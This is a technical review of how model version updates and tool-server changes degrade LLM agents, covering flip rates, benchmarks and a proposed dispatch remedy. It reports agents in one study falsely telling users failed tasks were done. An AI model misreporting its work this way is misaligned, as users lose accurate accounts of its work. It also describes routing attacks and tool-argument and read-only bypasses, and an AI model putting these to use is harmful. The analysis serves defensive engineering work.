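The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model gets wrong:

negative flip rate = P(new wrong | old right) = 10 / 80 = 12.5%

The two averages alone do not determine this rate. With scores of 80 and 85, the number of broken cases could be anything from 0 to 15. Users have usually built their work around the cases that succeed, so they immediately notice the ten that break, but they may have long since stopped trying the 15 that now work.

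Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured negative flips with fixed prompts across successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared the grades with those of human assessors. Between Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 and 3.5, exact agreement with the humans rose from 46.8% to 54.1% on one set of queries and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another, but the researchers still report a negative flip rate of 5.7%. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, agreement fell by more than 20 percentage points on both sets, and the reported negative flip rate was 28.0%.

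These rates probably understate the problem. They make sense as shares of all judgements, but Yu and colleagues describe them as shares of the judgements that the older model got right, which their other results rule out. GPT-4o mini agreed with the humans on at most about 60% of judgements. For agreement to fall by 20 points from there, GPT-5 mini must have got at least a third of those judgements wrong, which is more than the reported 28%. If the rates are shares of all judgements, the newer model got wrong roughly 10 to 12% of the judgements that the older one got right in the Gemini update, and nearly half in the GPT update.

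The researchers also tried a second prompt, in which the model grades each passage against a list of questions. Here the same move to GPT-5 mini improved agreement:

| Prompt | Query set | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | 2019 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Direct grading | 2020 | 60.3% | 38.7% |
| List of questions | 2019 | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| List of questions | 2020 | 50.4% | 51.4% |

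A team that had carefully compared both prompts on the old model would have chosen direct grading, which became the worse prompt after the update. This is good evidence that a prompt and a model need testing together, although grading passages is much simpler than running an agent.

Some flips may also be due to chance. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that average agreement hardly changed between runs. But individual judgements could still have varied, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. This matters most for the smallest flip rates, such as the 2.3% between Gemini Flash 3.7 and 3.8.

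*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) compares search components, which find passages for a language model to read. On 648 financial questions, a newer component fixed 184 searches that had failed with the old one and broke 28 of the 306 that had succeeded. As a baseline, the study also made two slight adjustments to the old component's settings, one of which broke only two searches and the other only four. For a model update, the equivalent baseline would be the number of tasks that change between success and failure across two runs of the old model.

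A company could also keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested this on small open-weight models by sending back the riskiest 10% of requests. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on 164 programming tasks, or about three tasks. No single warning sign for identifying risky requests worked best for every task and update, and some depend on internal data that commercial providers do not expose.

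### Outcomes that differ between versions

To count negative flips, a team needs a correct answer for every test case, and most real requests do not come with one. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a companion measure that needs only the outcomes. The team sorts what the system does with each request into types, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. It then calculates the share of requests for which the type differs between versions:

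D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here g(x) is the type of outcome for request x. Suppose the travel company replays 1,000 old requests in a test environment. The old version books a flight for 900 and asks a question about the other 100. The new version asks about 60 requests that the old one booked, and books 20 that the old one asked about. The number of bookings falls by only 40, but D is 80 / 1,000, or 8%. Staff can inspect those 80 requests. Some of the differences may be improvements, so a high D is not in itself a failure.

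The measure cannot detect a change within a type. If the new version booked every flight for the wrong day, the outcome would still be "booked" and D would be zero. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside tests of correctness. An agent may also choose differently when the same version runs twice, so the company should first compare runs of the old version with each other. The paper is conceptual and includes no data on how well the measure works.

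### "Change nothing, change everything"

Lyu and colleagues use this phrase, which reverses the older machine learning principle, to describe how a provider's updates affect agents. In interviews they held between February and May 2026, one person said that a new model version can make the whole system better or worse when the team has changed nothing. Another said that the best choice of model changes constantly. A small model suits a particular task until, a few days later, a different model is updated and does the task better.

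The interviewees' complaint that old harness rules become "shackles" on a stronger model has some support elsewhere. *MuninAI* (2026) cites results from AstaBench, a benchmark for agents, in which a frontier model modestly improved a generic agent but made several specialised agents worse. This may be because builders had fitted the specialised agents more closely to the earlier model.

Based on their interviews, Lyu and colleagues suggest separating the durable parts of a harness from those that only compensate for a model's current weaknesses. One interviewee expected context management and fast verification to last, but shallow workarounds to become obsolete with the next release. In the survey, 67.9% of respondents rated this separation effective. More approved of two remedies for testing in general: 78.2% favored testing in layers with private, regularly updated tasks, and 75.3% favored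 cutting costs with representative subsets, staged runs and smaller models.

Testing only a subset of cases makes it practical to test more changes, but it can miss negative flips. In the example with ten broken cases in 100, a random subset of 20 would contain two of them on average, and would miss all ten about 10% of the time. A subset chosen by risk should catch more, if the team knows where the risks are.

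All of these data are self-reported, so the ratings show what builders believe works. Nobody compared teams that used a practice with teams that did not. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and 55 of the 80 survey respondents came through Prolific, an online recruitment service. A ten-point gap between two remedies represents only about eight respondents.

Some companies leave the adaptation to a vendor. *Build or Adopt?* (2026) compares two ways of using agents to test car interfaces at Volvo. If Volvo maintains its own harness, it has to revise components such as prompts for every model generation it adopts. If it uses a vendor's harness, the vendor does most of that work, and Volvo maintains its own instructions, tool descriptions and some smaller agents. This saves Volvo work, but the vendor also decides when the harness changes, as users of Claude Code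 discovered.

### Pinning a model until it retires

Version pinning is the most direct defence against an unwanted update. OpenAI, for example, offers a model under a general alias, such as "gpt-5", and as a dated snapshot, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". A builder who pins the snapshot can test a successor before switching to it. Tools need to be pinned separately, and the provider can still change the servers that run a pinned model. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 without any change to the API. The bugs included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

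Every pin on a hosted model also has an end date, because providers retire old models. These are recent notices from two providers:

| Model | Date of notice | Last date | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
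| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | GPT-6 Sol |

Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, according to its *Model deprecations* policy, and requests to a retired model fail. Models are usually deprecated about a year after release, according to Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and did not explain why in the notice.

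Returning to the alias does not extend the deadline. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asked on OpenAI's forum whether it would be safe to move from the dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini to the alias, but OpenAI lists the same shutdown date for both.

The people who have to migrate may not deal with the model provider directly. The automation platform Make warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Make suggested replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6, whereas Anthropic now recommends Sonnet 5.5. A company that waits may therefore skip a migration, but it has to move across more versions at once. Under the direct grading prompt, Yu and colleagues report a flip rate of 4.8% between Gemini Flash 2.5 and 3.5, about twice the rate between 3.7 and 3.8. It is unclear whether several small updates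 would break fewer cases in total than one large one.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the same version indefinitely, though it has to maintain those servers and forgo later improvements. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. Most customers of hosted models will eventually have to switch models, so pinning mainly gives them time to prepare.

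Moving to a new model can also require changes to the harness and the tests. Many teams make test results more repeatable by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, to zero. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. Teams that adopt that version have to edit their requests and may need more test runs to tell a regression from chance. OpenAI customers who built their tests with its Evals tools also have to move those tests to other software at about the same time as they change models, because the tools are due to shut down on 30 November 2026, 11 days before GPT-5.

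## How twelve models coped when their tools changed

A company that pins its model can still be affected when someone else changes the tools its agent uses. In principle, an agent should handle this better than an ordinary program. If a calendar service renames a field from "attendees" to "guests", a program that sends the old name stops working. An agent receives the current tool definition as part of its input, so it can read the new name and use it. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve language models adapt to such changes.

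### How often tool servers change

Liu and colleagues first checked 1,869 remote tool servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, once a week. The share that responded properly fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to compatibility problems caused by updates, because the most common failures were "bad request" and "internal server error". These errors do not establish the cause. An abandoned server can also return an internal error, and "bad request" means only that the server rejected that request, so some of these servers may still have worked for other clients.

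The study also covered 515 servers that developers had published on NPM, a registry of JavaScript packages, in about 18 versions each. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and dropped another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. The paper's introduction describes all 54.6% as deleted or replaced, but most of these tools survived in altered form. Servers also tended to gain tools and arguments over time, and their descriptions grew longer. The input to an agent connected to these servers is therefore likely to change, and usually to grow.

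### Eleven kinds of change

Many old versions no longer ran, so Liu and colleagues simulated the changes. They took 123 working servers with 1,272 tools and used the language model DeepSeek-Chat to write 201 tasks. The average task requires about four tool calls and gives the agent 26 tool definitions.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, acted as the servers' developer. In each round, it chose one of eleven kinds of change and edited the server's code. Automatic tests then checked the result.

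| Level | Kinds of change |
|---|---|
| Tool | Add a tool; replace a tool; remove a tool and move its function into another; add a tool and rewrite related descriptions |
| Argument | Add optional arguments; change limits, types or required status; remove arguments; add or remove arguments and update the tool's description |
| Description | Reword the tool's description, the descriptions of its arguments, or both |

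The agents attempted each task on the original servers, on the servers after three rounds of changes, and on the servers after five rounds. They always had the right servers available, so the scores do not reflect any difficulty in finding them.

Six of the eleven kinds of change are designed to leave old calls working. A fixed program would not be affected by a new tool, a new optional argument or a reworded description. Much of the benchmark therefore tests whether agents stay reliable through changes that would not break ordinary software.

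### A train search before and after an update

In one task, a user planning a business trip from Beijing to Shanghai next Wednesday asks the agent to find morning high-speed trains and add them to a travel list. With the original server, the agent passed the city names to a tool called "get-tickets", which returned the trains between them, and the agent earned a perfect score.

The update added a note to the description of the departure argument, saying that another tool could look up station codes. The argument still accepted either a name or a code, but the note led the agent to look up codes first. It then searched only between the two stations whose codes it had found, so its results were incomplete and its score fell to 5 out of 10.

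GPT-5.4's score on a similar task, for a trip from Hangzhou to Beijing, fell from 10 to 4 after the tool gained optional arguments for a minimum and a maximum price. The agent set both to zero, and the server correctly reported that no trains matched. The agent then made more faulty calls. In both cases, a program that kept sending the old request should still have found the trains.

### How much the scores fell

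DeepSeek-Chat also graded the agents' work from 1 to 10. These are the scores for task fulfilment, which measures how much of the request the agent completed, for seven of the twelve models:

| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
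| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The falls of 13.7% and 14.4% are relative, and each amounts to about one point on the scale. The grading guide ties the score to the share of requirements the agent met, so a point represents roughly a tenth of a task's requirements. A 14% fall in the score does not mean that 14% more tasks failed.

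Nine of the twelve models scored lower after five rounds. The other three rose by 0.11 points or less, within the variation between repeated evaluations. Two of these three scored below 4 throughout, so their scores had little room to fall. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on the original servers, so a team that tested them only on unchanged tools would have had no reason to prefer Opus. When the tools changed, Opus's score fell much less than those of the other two.

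For these three models, Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort the errors in the trajectories. Planning errors include skipping a necessary step, repeating steps in a loop and stopping too early. Reasoning errors include misreading a tool's reply. Both kinds increased by about a third. The paper reports increases of 34.1% and 35.6%, but is inconsistent about which figure is for planning and which is for reasoning. Malformed calls and wrong choices of tool did not increase significantly, so a format check would have caught few of the additional errors. It would accept a maximum price of zero, for example, because zero is a valid number.

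### Why additions did more harm than removals

Liu and colleagues estimated that adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points. Adding a tool and rewriting related descriptions lowered them by 0.90, and rewording a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13, while removing arguments and replacing a tool slightly raised them.

The order makes sense because the model reads every definition it receives. A new tool adds an option at each step, and a new description can suggest a different route, as in the train search. Removing a tool leaves the model with less to read and fewer options. But the simulated developer had to move a removed tool's essential function into another tool, so the result applies to removing redundant tools. Removing a tool that a task needs, with no substitute, would do more harm.

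The sizes of these effects are less reliable than their ranking. When several changes affected the same task, the researchers divided the change in score equally among them, so some of the loss caused by harmful changes was attributed to harmless ones. The three models lost only 0.80 points on average over all five rounds, so it is hard to treat −0.96 as the typical effect of one added tool.

Other experiments found similar effects from adding tools but different effects from changing descriptions. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 dialogues that each require one tool call. Adding a tool with an overlapping description lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Rewording descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points, and changing the argument format, mainly by renaming arguments,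 lowered it by only 0.7. Renaming would break a fixed program, so the small drop supports the case for agents on this point.

By contrast, in *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting a tool's description did about four times as much harm as adding or removing a tool, in the one model they examined this way. Their new descriptions were false, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues had added outdated examples and marketing language without changing what the tool did. New wording seems to do little harm unless it gives an agent different information about what a tool does or which step should come next.

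### How much repairs and extra modules helped

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried a simple repair. A program checks each call against the tool's current definition and, if they do not match, sends the model a list of the errors so that it can try again. This raised accuracy on the altered tools from 71.7% to 81.3%. In a separate test, running the model again without the list gave 72.7%, so the list accounts for most of the gain. About a third of the corrected answers had been wrong before the tools changed. The repair works only when a call visibly conflicts with the definition, so it would not have helped with the zero-price search.

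Liu and colleagues instead added modules to GPT-5.4 on the servers with five rounds of changes, where its score was 6.24. Explicit planning raised this to 6.52, reflection (in which the agent reviews its own mistakes) to 6.60, and a memory of workflows from earlier tasks to 6.71. Memory recovered almost half of the lost point. But the researchers tested the modules only on the changed servers. They might have raised the score just as much on the original servers, which would mean they made the agent better in general but no more adaptable.

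### How realistic the test is

The researchers compared updates using models that represent code as numbers, and found that the simulated updates were about as similar to real ones as consecutive real updates were to each other. But they had told the simulated developer to make extensive changes, and five rounds of these may be harsher than a normal series of updates. They also excluded servers that require an access key, which companies often maintain and which are often updated more frequently.

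As a check on real versions, Liu and colleagues ran 86 tasks on 50 historical server versions. GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower than on the current versions, Sonnet 4.6 11.7% lower and Opus 4.6 4.1% lower. These agents therefore did better after the developers' updates, probably because the researchers had written the tasks for the current servers. Liu and colleagues take the results as confirmation that real changes also cause problems, but the comparison shows that a mismatch between tasks and tools lowers scores, not that updates usually make agents worse.

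The grading instructions are also inconsistent. They tell the judge to ignore unnecessary calls when scoring task fulfilment, but include an example in which a single unnecessary call reduces the credit for that part to zero. Some of the measured fall may therefore come from attempts that included unnecessary calls but still reached a correct result. Three human experts ranked the same agent's attempts at the different stages, and their rankings agreed fairly well with those of three language-model judges (average correlations of 0.73 to 0.85). This agreement supports the finding that performance fell, but provides little evidence of how far.

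### Results from newer models

Several of the twelve models already have successors, which also appear to be affected by such changes. Xu and colleagues altered tool definitions, users' requests, written procedures and earlier context by removing information, adding irrelevant material or inserting errors. Across all these alterations, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% of its score on one set of tasks and 12.6% on another, while Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8% and 11.6%. More capable models tended to lose less, but with ten models and 25 tasks per set, the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

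*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) takes a large catalogue of tools through six versions, in which tools split, merge or disappear while the underlying functions remain available. It scores agents by checking whether they made the required changes to a database, rather than by using a model as a judge. The best result was only 42.3%, for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 30.0%. Agents also had to find the right tools in a crowded and badly documented catalogue, so these low scores do not measure the harm done by the changes alone.

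A newer model can perform worse than an older one when given the same error message. When a login expires, many tool servers return a message telling the user to run a terminal command, which an agent limited to the server's tools cannot do. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra stopped in almost every trial with this kind of message. Recovery was 45% when the message gave the terminal command and 84% when it named the login tool instead. The paper suggests that newer models give more weight to written instructions, so a badly written message can do more harm after a model upgrade.

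### Agents that remember the old tools

An agent may also ignore the new definition because it remembers an old call. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, gave six mostly small models a task such as scheduling a meeting, then silently changed the service and gave them a similar task. The changed service accepted outdated calls without an error but did not carry them out as intended. (*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) deals with a related problem, calls that stay valid while their effect changes.)

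When the tool definition listed the new field name or values, agents with no earlier experience nearly always succeeded, but those that had used the old version succeeded in only 49% of runs. They copied their earlier call even though the definition showed the correct field. When the documentation was incomplete, agents succeeded in 63% of runs without experience, 100% with experience of the current version and 23% with experience of the old one. Experienced agents looked up the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. In 347 of the 348 runs that failed with complete documentation, they told the user that the task was done.

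These results qualify the benefit that Liu and colleagues found for memory. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) likewise found that memories from earlier versions often reduced tool calls but lowered task completion. Qiao and colleagues tested four methods of learning reusable skills. All four helped at first, but in two later versions, an agent using one of them did worse than an agent without skills. Updating individual skills as the tools changed worked slightly better than freezing the collection or rebuilding it.

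Announcing the update barely helped the agents in *Experience Rot*. Having them read back the stored result after each change worked, because the calendar entry showed that the participants were missing. However, this more than doubled the number of model calls.

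## GitHub's tool server: the same call with a different effect

The agents in *Experience Rot* failed because they ignored the current tool definition. But an agent that follows the current definition correctly can still cause an effect nobody approved if the tool changes after the model writes the call. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, by Geonwoo Kim and Brent ByungHoon Kang of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, shows how this can happen with GitHub's tool server, which lets agents work with code repositories.

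The harness controls when a finished call is sent and which copy of the server receives it. Before the harness sends the call, a person may have to approve it, the connection may drop, or the operator may update the server. An ordinary MCP call doesn't identify the version of the tool whose definition the model read. MCP software does exchange a version number, but for the protocol, not the tool.

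### A private repository that becomes public

GitHub's "create_repository" tool has an optional setting called "private". In version 1.3, a call that leaves it out creates a public repository. GitHub's developers changed this default in June 2026. GitHub (2026) states in the documentation for version 1.4 that a repository is private when the setting is omitted. The new default is safer, but a rollback at the wrong moment can turn it into a trap:

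1. The harness fetches the tool definitions from version 1.4 and passes them to the model.
2. A user asks for a private repository called "project-x". Since private is the default, the model writes a call that contains only the name.
3. The harness holds the call until a person approves it.
4. While the call is waiting, the operator finds an unrelated fault in version 1.4 and rolls the server back to 1.3.
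5. The person approves the call, and the harness sends it unchanged.
6. The handler in version 1.3 finds no "private" setting and asks GitHub for a public repository.

Both versions accept the call, so a format check does not detect the problem. The model does not run again before the call is sent, and the approval still matches the call word for word. The rollback restored the behaviour of version 1.3, as the operator intended. Kim and Kang call this failure schema-epoch drift. They note that an attacker who controlled the routing could cause it deliberately by withdrawing the copies that run version 1.4 while a call awaits approval.

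An upgrade with the same timing would cause a less risky mistake. A call that relied on version 1.3 to create a public repository would create a private one under 1.4, and the user could publish it later. An exposed repository is harder to correct, because making it private again does not retrieve the copies other people have taken.

The researchers ran unmodified releases of both versions with fake credentials and captured the requests with a local recorder. They created no real repositories. The results show that the failure is possible with real software, but the researchers did not report any real leaks or estimate how often such a change happens while a call is pending.

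### Why comparing definitions is not enough

In the GitHub example, the definition changed along with the default. A harness that compared the current definition with the one the model had read could have noticed the difference and cancelled the call. The same is true of Microsoft's tool server for its Azure cloud, where a new version added a setting that keeps a resource off the public network by default. In two other cases, the developers changed only the handler:

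| Tool server | Versions | Definition | Effect on the newer version | Effect on the older version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.4.0 and 1.3.0 | Changed | Private repository | Public repository |
| Azure | 2.0.0-beta.32 and beta.31 | Changed | Public network access off | Public network access on |
| Git | 2025.12.18 and 2025.11.25 | Unchanged | Call rejected | File written |
| DBHub | 0.22.6 and 0.22.2 | Unchanged | Call rejected | Database changed |

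The Git server lets an agent run commands in Git, the program that tracks versions of code. Its older handler passed an argument straight to Git, so if the argument began with a dash, such as "--output=" followed by a file path, Git treated it as an option and could overwrite that file. The newer handler rejects such arguments. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of this flaw, lists 2025.12.17 as the first fixed version, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), updated later, lists 2025.12.18. An operator should therefore check more than one record before choosing a safe version to return to.

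DBHub, which connects agents to databases, has a read-only mode. According to DBHub's *Read-Only Mode Enforcement*, its code checks whether the first keyword of a command is on a list of permitted ones. For SQLite databases, the list includes "pragma", which can either read a setting or change it. One of the commands Kim and Kang follow across releases, "PRAGMA user_version =" followed by a number, starts with this keyword and changes the database. In their test of read-only mode, version 0.22.2 let the call change the database, and version 0.22.6 rejected it in all five runs.

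Neither fix changes the tool definitions the model reads, so fetching them again would not reveal a rollback. A call written after the rollback would be as dangerous as one already pending. Before rolling back, an operator therefore needs to know which security flaws the newer version fixed, as well as which calls are pending.

Reconnecting can also change a call's effect. In a test with a tool server for OpenClaw, a small model made a call to get the task list in an empty session. After a reconnection, the same call reached another session and returned a task the researchers had placed there. This happened in all three runs, although the relevant definitions were identical.

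### Tests with a live model and mixed versions

Kim and Kang tested whether a commercial agent would keep an outdated call. They connected GPT-5.6 Sol, running through OpenAI's Codex, to an artificial tool with an optional recipient. The model left the recipient out, and Codex held each call for permission. While the calls were on hold, Kim and Kang changed the default recipient and sent the standard notification that the tools had changed. Codex kept the original arguments, and all 12 calls went to the new recipient. In six control runs with no change or a compatible one, the calls had the original effect. In two more runs, a strict check stopped the calls.

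The test made twelve calls to one artificial tool. This small sample matters less than it would in a test of the model's judgement, because the model had finished its work before the update and the result depended on how the software handled a stored call. The test shows that a notification did not make this version of Codex reconsider the call. Other harnesses might behave differently.

The problem can also occur without a long wait for approval, during a gradual rollout. Old and new versions then run side by side, so an agent can get a definition from one and send its call to the other. The researchers put two copies of each version of GitHub's server behind a load balancer, which distributes requests across servers. Whenever a call based on version 1.4's definition omitted the setting and reached version 1.3, it requested a public repository.

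The frequency of this mismatch depends on how far the rollout has progressed. If a share q of the servers runs the new version, and the load balancer chooses a server independently for each request, then:

P(definition from new version, call handled by old version) = q(1 − q)

This is 9% when a tenth of the servers run the new version and 25% when half do. Only calls that depend on a changed default would have a different effect. The formula will not be exact for a harness that seldom fetches definitions.

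Sending all of an agent's requests to the same copy of the server, which engineers call sticky routing, removed the mismatch in the test. MCP used to encourage this by letting a server give each client a session identifier that tied the client to the copy that had issued it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The version of MCP released on 28 July 2026 has no such sessions, so any copy can handle any request. Model Context Protocol presents this as an advantage, and it does make large services simpler to run. GitHub, which adopted the new version early, no longer has to read session data from a database on every call. But an operator who wants sticky routing now has to arrange it separately.

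Sticky routing also cannot help after a complete rollback, when no copy of the newer version remains. In a second deployment, Kim and Kang used ContextForge, an IBM gateway that stores imported tool definitions, with four copies of GitHub's server. The model wrote its call from the stored definition for version 1.4. A standard gradual update then replaced all four copies with version 1.3, while the service's address stayed the same. Every call held through the update produced a request for a public repository.

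### Tying each call to an implementation

The proposed remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the implementation whose definition the model read. A gateway between the harness and the tool servers signs a record that links each definition to an exact version and configuration. The harness hides this record from the model and stores it with the call, along with at most one authorised substitute. When the call is due to run, the gateway sends it to the original implementation if possible, and may use the substitute only after the original has retired. If neither is available, the gateway refuses the call, and the agent has to write a new one and obtain any required approval again.

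In mathematical terms, let A(t) be the set of implementations that may run a particular call at time t, where t = 0 is the moment the model writes it:

A(t₂) ⊆ A(t₁) ⊆ A(0), for t₂ ≥ t₁

The set can shrink, for example when somebody revokes the substitute, but it can never grow. A check just before the call takes effect confirms that the chosen server is still the right one.

The rule about retirement also matters because the original server may still be carrying out the call after a connection drops. In all 20 tests in which the original still had an active claim on the call, a simpler fallback switched to the substitute as soon as the original became unreachable, while the proposed method blocked the switch.

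A substitute must also keep within the effects that the original call was allowed to have:

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects

For "project-x", the permitted effects are the creation of that repository, in the right account, with visibility no wider than private. Software predicts a call's effects by analysing the handler's source code with a profile, a set of rules that somebody has written and reviewed for that tool. If the call omits the "private" setting, the software predicts a private repository under version 1.4 and a public one under 1.3, so version 1.3 cannot be the substitute. If the call sets "private" to true, the repository will be private under either version, and 1.3 is acceptable. The method can therefore accept a release for some calls and reject it for others.

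Kim and Kang argue that somebody must authorise the substitute in advance, even if its effects are acceptable, because an approval may cover the implementation itself, including its configuration and its access to credentials. Adding another implementation later would extend what the person had approved. In their test, version 1.5 completed a pending call in all three runs when the harness had recorded its certificate from the start, and in none when the same certificate arrived later. They acknowledge that an organisation could instead approve any future implementation whose effects stay within the limits. That would be more convenient and probably adequate where people care only about the result, but it depends entirely on those limits being complete.

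### Four policies for six pending calls

The researchers compared the method with three simpler policies. They wrote and approved six calls under version 1.4, then retired that version and left only 1.3. Three of the calls requested a private repository, and the other three omitted the setting.

| Policy | Explicit calls completed | Calls with setting omitted completed | Public repositories requested | Calls needing new approval |
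|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning to version 1.4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Refuse version 1.3 for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Approve version 1.3 for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

The test confirms that the software works as designed, but the six calls were only two distinct calls, each repeated three times. The test does not show how much work the method would save an organisation. Exact pinning was just as safe but required three extra approvals. Those might take a few minutes if the agent's user is available, or much longer if a security team has to review each action again. The operator could also keep version 1.4 running for pending calls only, unless the fault that prompted the rollback makes this too risky.

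### The costs and some cheaper remedies

Writing the profiles probably takes the most work. The researchers wrote four, each covering one path through one tool server, and GitHub's server alone offers dozens of tools. The profiles worked without adjustment on 29 of 32 official releases. In the other three, DBHub's developers had moved the relevant code, so the software referred those releases for human review. This result is encouraging, but the researchers chose the releases around four known changes, and profiles may need adjustment more often for tools whose code changes more frequently. Writing a profile also requires access to the source code, which a company may not have for a commercial tool server. If a profile omits an effect, the gateway can approve a harmful substitute.

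The method also adds a gateway and a registry that the organisation must trust and keep available, because no new calls can run while the registry is down. With copies of the system spread over three virtual machines, the method added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call when calls ran one at a time, which is negligible for most agents. But with 32 calls at once, the system handled 62.7% as many requests as it did without the method.

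Allowing only one substitute is also a limitation. In August 2025, Microsoft said in the Azure server's changelog that it would publish two releases a week, installed automatically by default. At that pace, both the original version and its substitute could be replaced while a call waited a week for approval.

Always stating the setting takes much less work, and in the GitHub tests it kept the repository private under both versions. A developer could enforce this by making "private" a required argument, although programs that omit it would then stop working. But the older Azure version has no code that reads the network setting, so a call that explicitly turns public access off might still leave it on. In the Git and DBHub cases, no setting would make the call safe. In another of Kim and Kang's tests, prompts led the model to state safe values, but nine of 16 completed calls still reached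 a different version from the one whose definition the model had read.

Developers can also use version numbers to warn of a change. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends raising the major version number when a change to a tool's definition would break existing use, and keeping the old definition available during the transition. But GitHub's server went from 1.3 to 1.4, which by this convention indicates a compatible change. A harness that cancelled pending calls only after a major update, such as 1.4 to 2.0, would have let the call through. Keeping the old definition would be safe only if the old handler also stayed available to carry out its calls.

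Automatic checks of the definitions can reduce the number of approvals, but they too can miss changes in behaviour. *SchemaCaps* (2026) proposes a check for updates that widen an agent's permissions. It requires fewer approvals than pinning, but it accepts a change in behaviour without warning if the definition shows only a new description or tighter limits on the arguments.

For most teams, the sensible minimum is to state security settings explicitly and to cancel pending calls whenever the tool server's version changes, including after a rollback, so the agent can rewrite them from the current definitions. Cancelling the calls loses approvals that formation-consistent dispatch would preserve, but it requires no profiles, only a reliable way to detect version changes.

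## Tool updates after approval: what the registry and client software show

Cancelling pending calls after an update works only if the harness learns of the update. Permissions have the same problem. Many harnesses ask a person to approve a tool before an agent uses it, and the approval usually stays in force when the tool's developers release new versions. Records from the public MCP registry give a rough idea of how often servers change after approval. Tests of client software, the programs and libraries that connect agents to tool servers, show whether it asks the person to approve a tool again after it changes.

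### How often registry entries change

The registry lists tool servers under fixed names. Anyone can publish a server, and a client looks up its name to find the package to install or the remote address to contact. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared the descriptions, packages and remote addresses of consecutive versions.

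| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Silent change | 3,612 | 40.6% |
| Reworded description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Remote address on a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the server keeps its identifiers while its meaning or destination changes. Any rewording of the description counts, even a spelling correction. Servers with reworded descriptions make up about 90% of the silent group. The last two rows of the table add up exactly to the silent total, which would mean that no server had both a reworded description and a new host. That seems unlikely, so the census may have counted some servers twice, and the true silent share may lie between 36.4% and 40.6%.

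These percentages leave out the 12,743 servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers changed what they advertise and 1.7% moved to a different host.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026 and found it fairly stable. About 75% of entries never changed, and the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If these changes had fallen on servers at random, the share that changed within 30 days would have been:

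1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 36%

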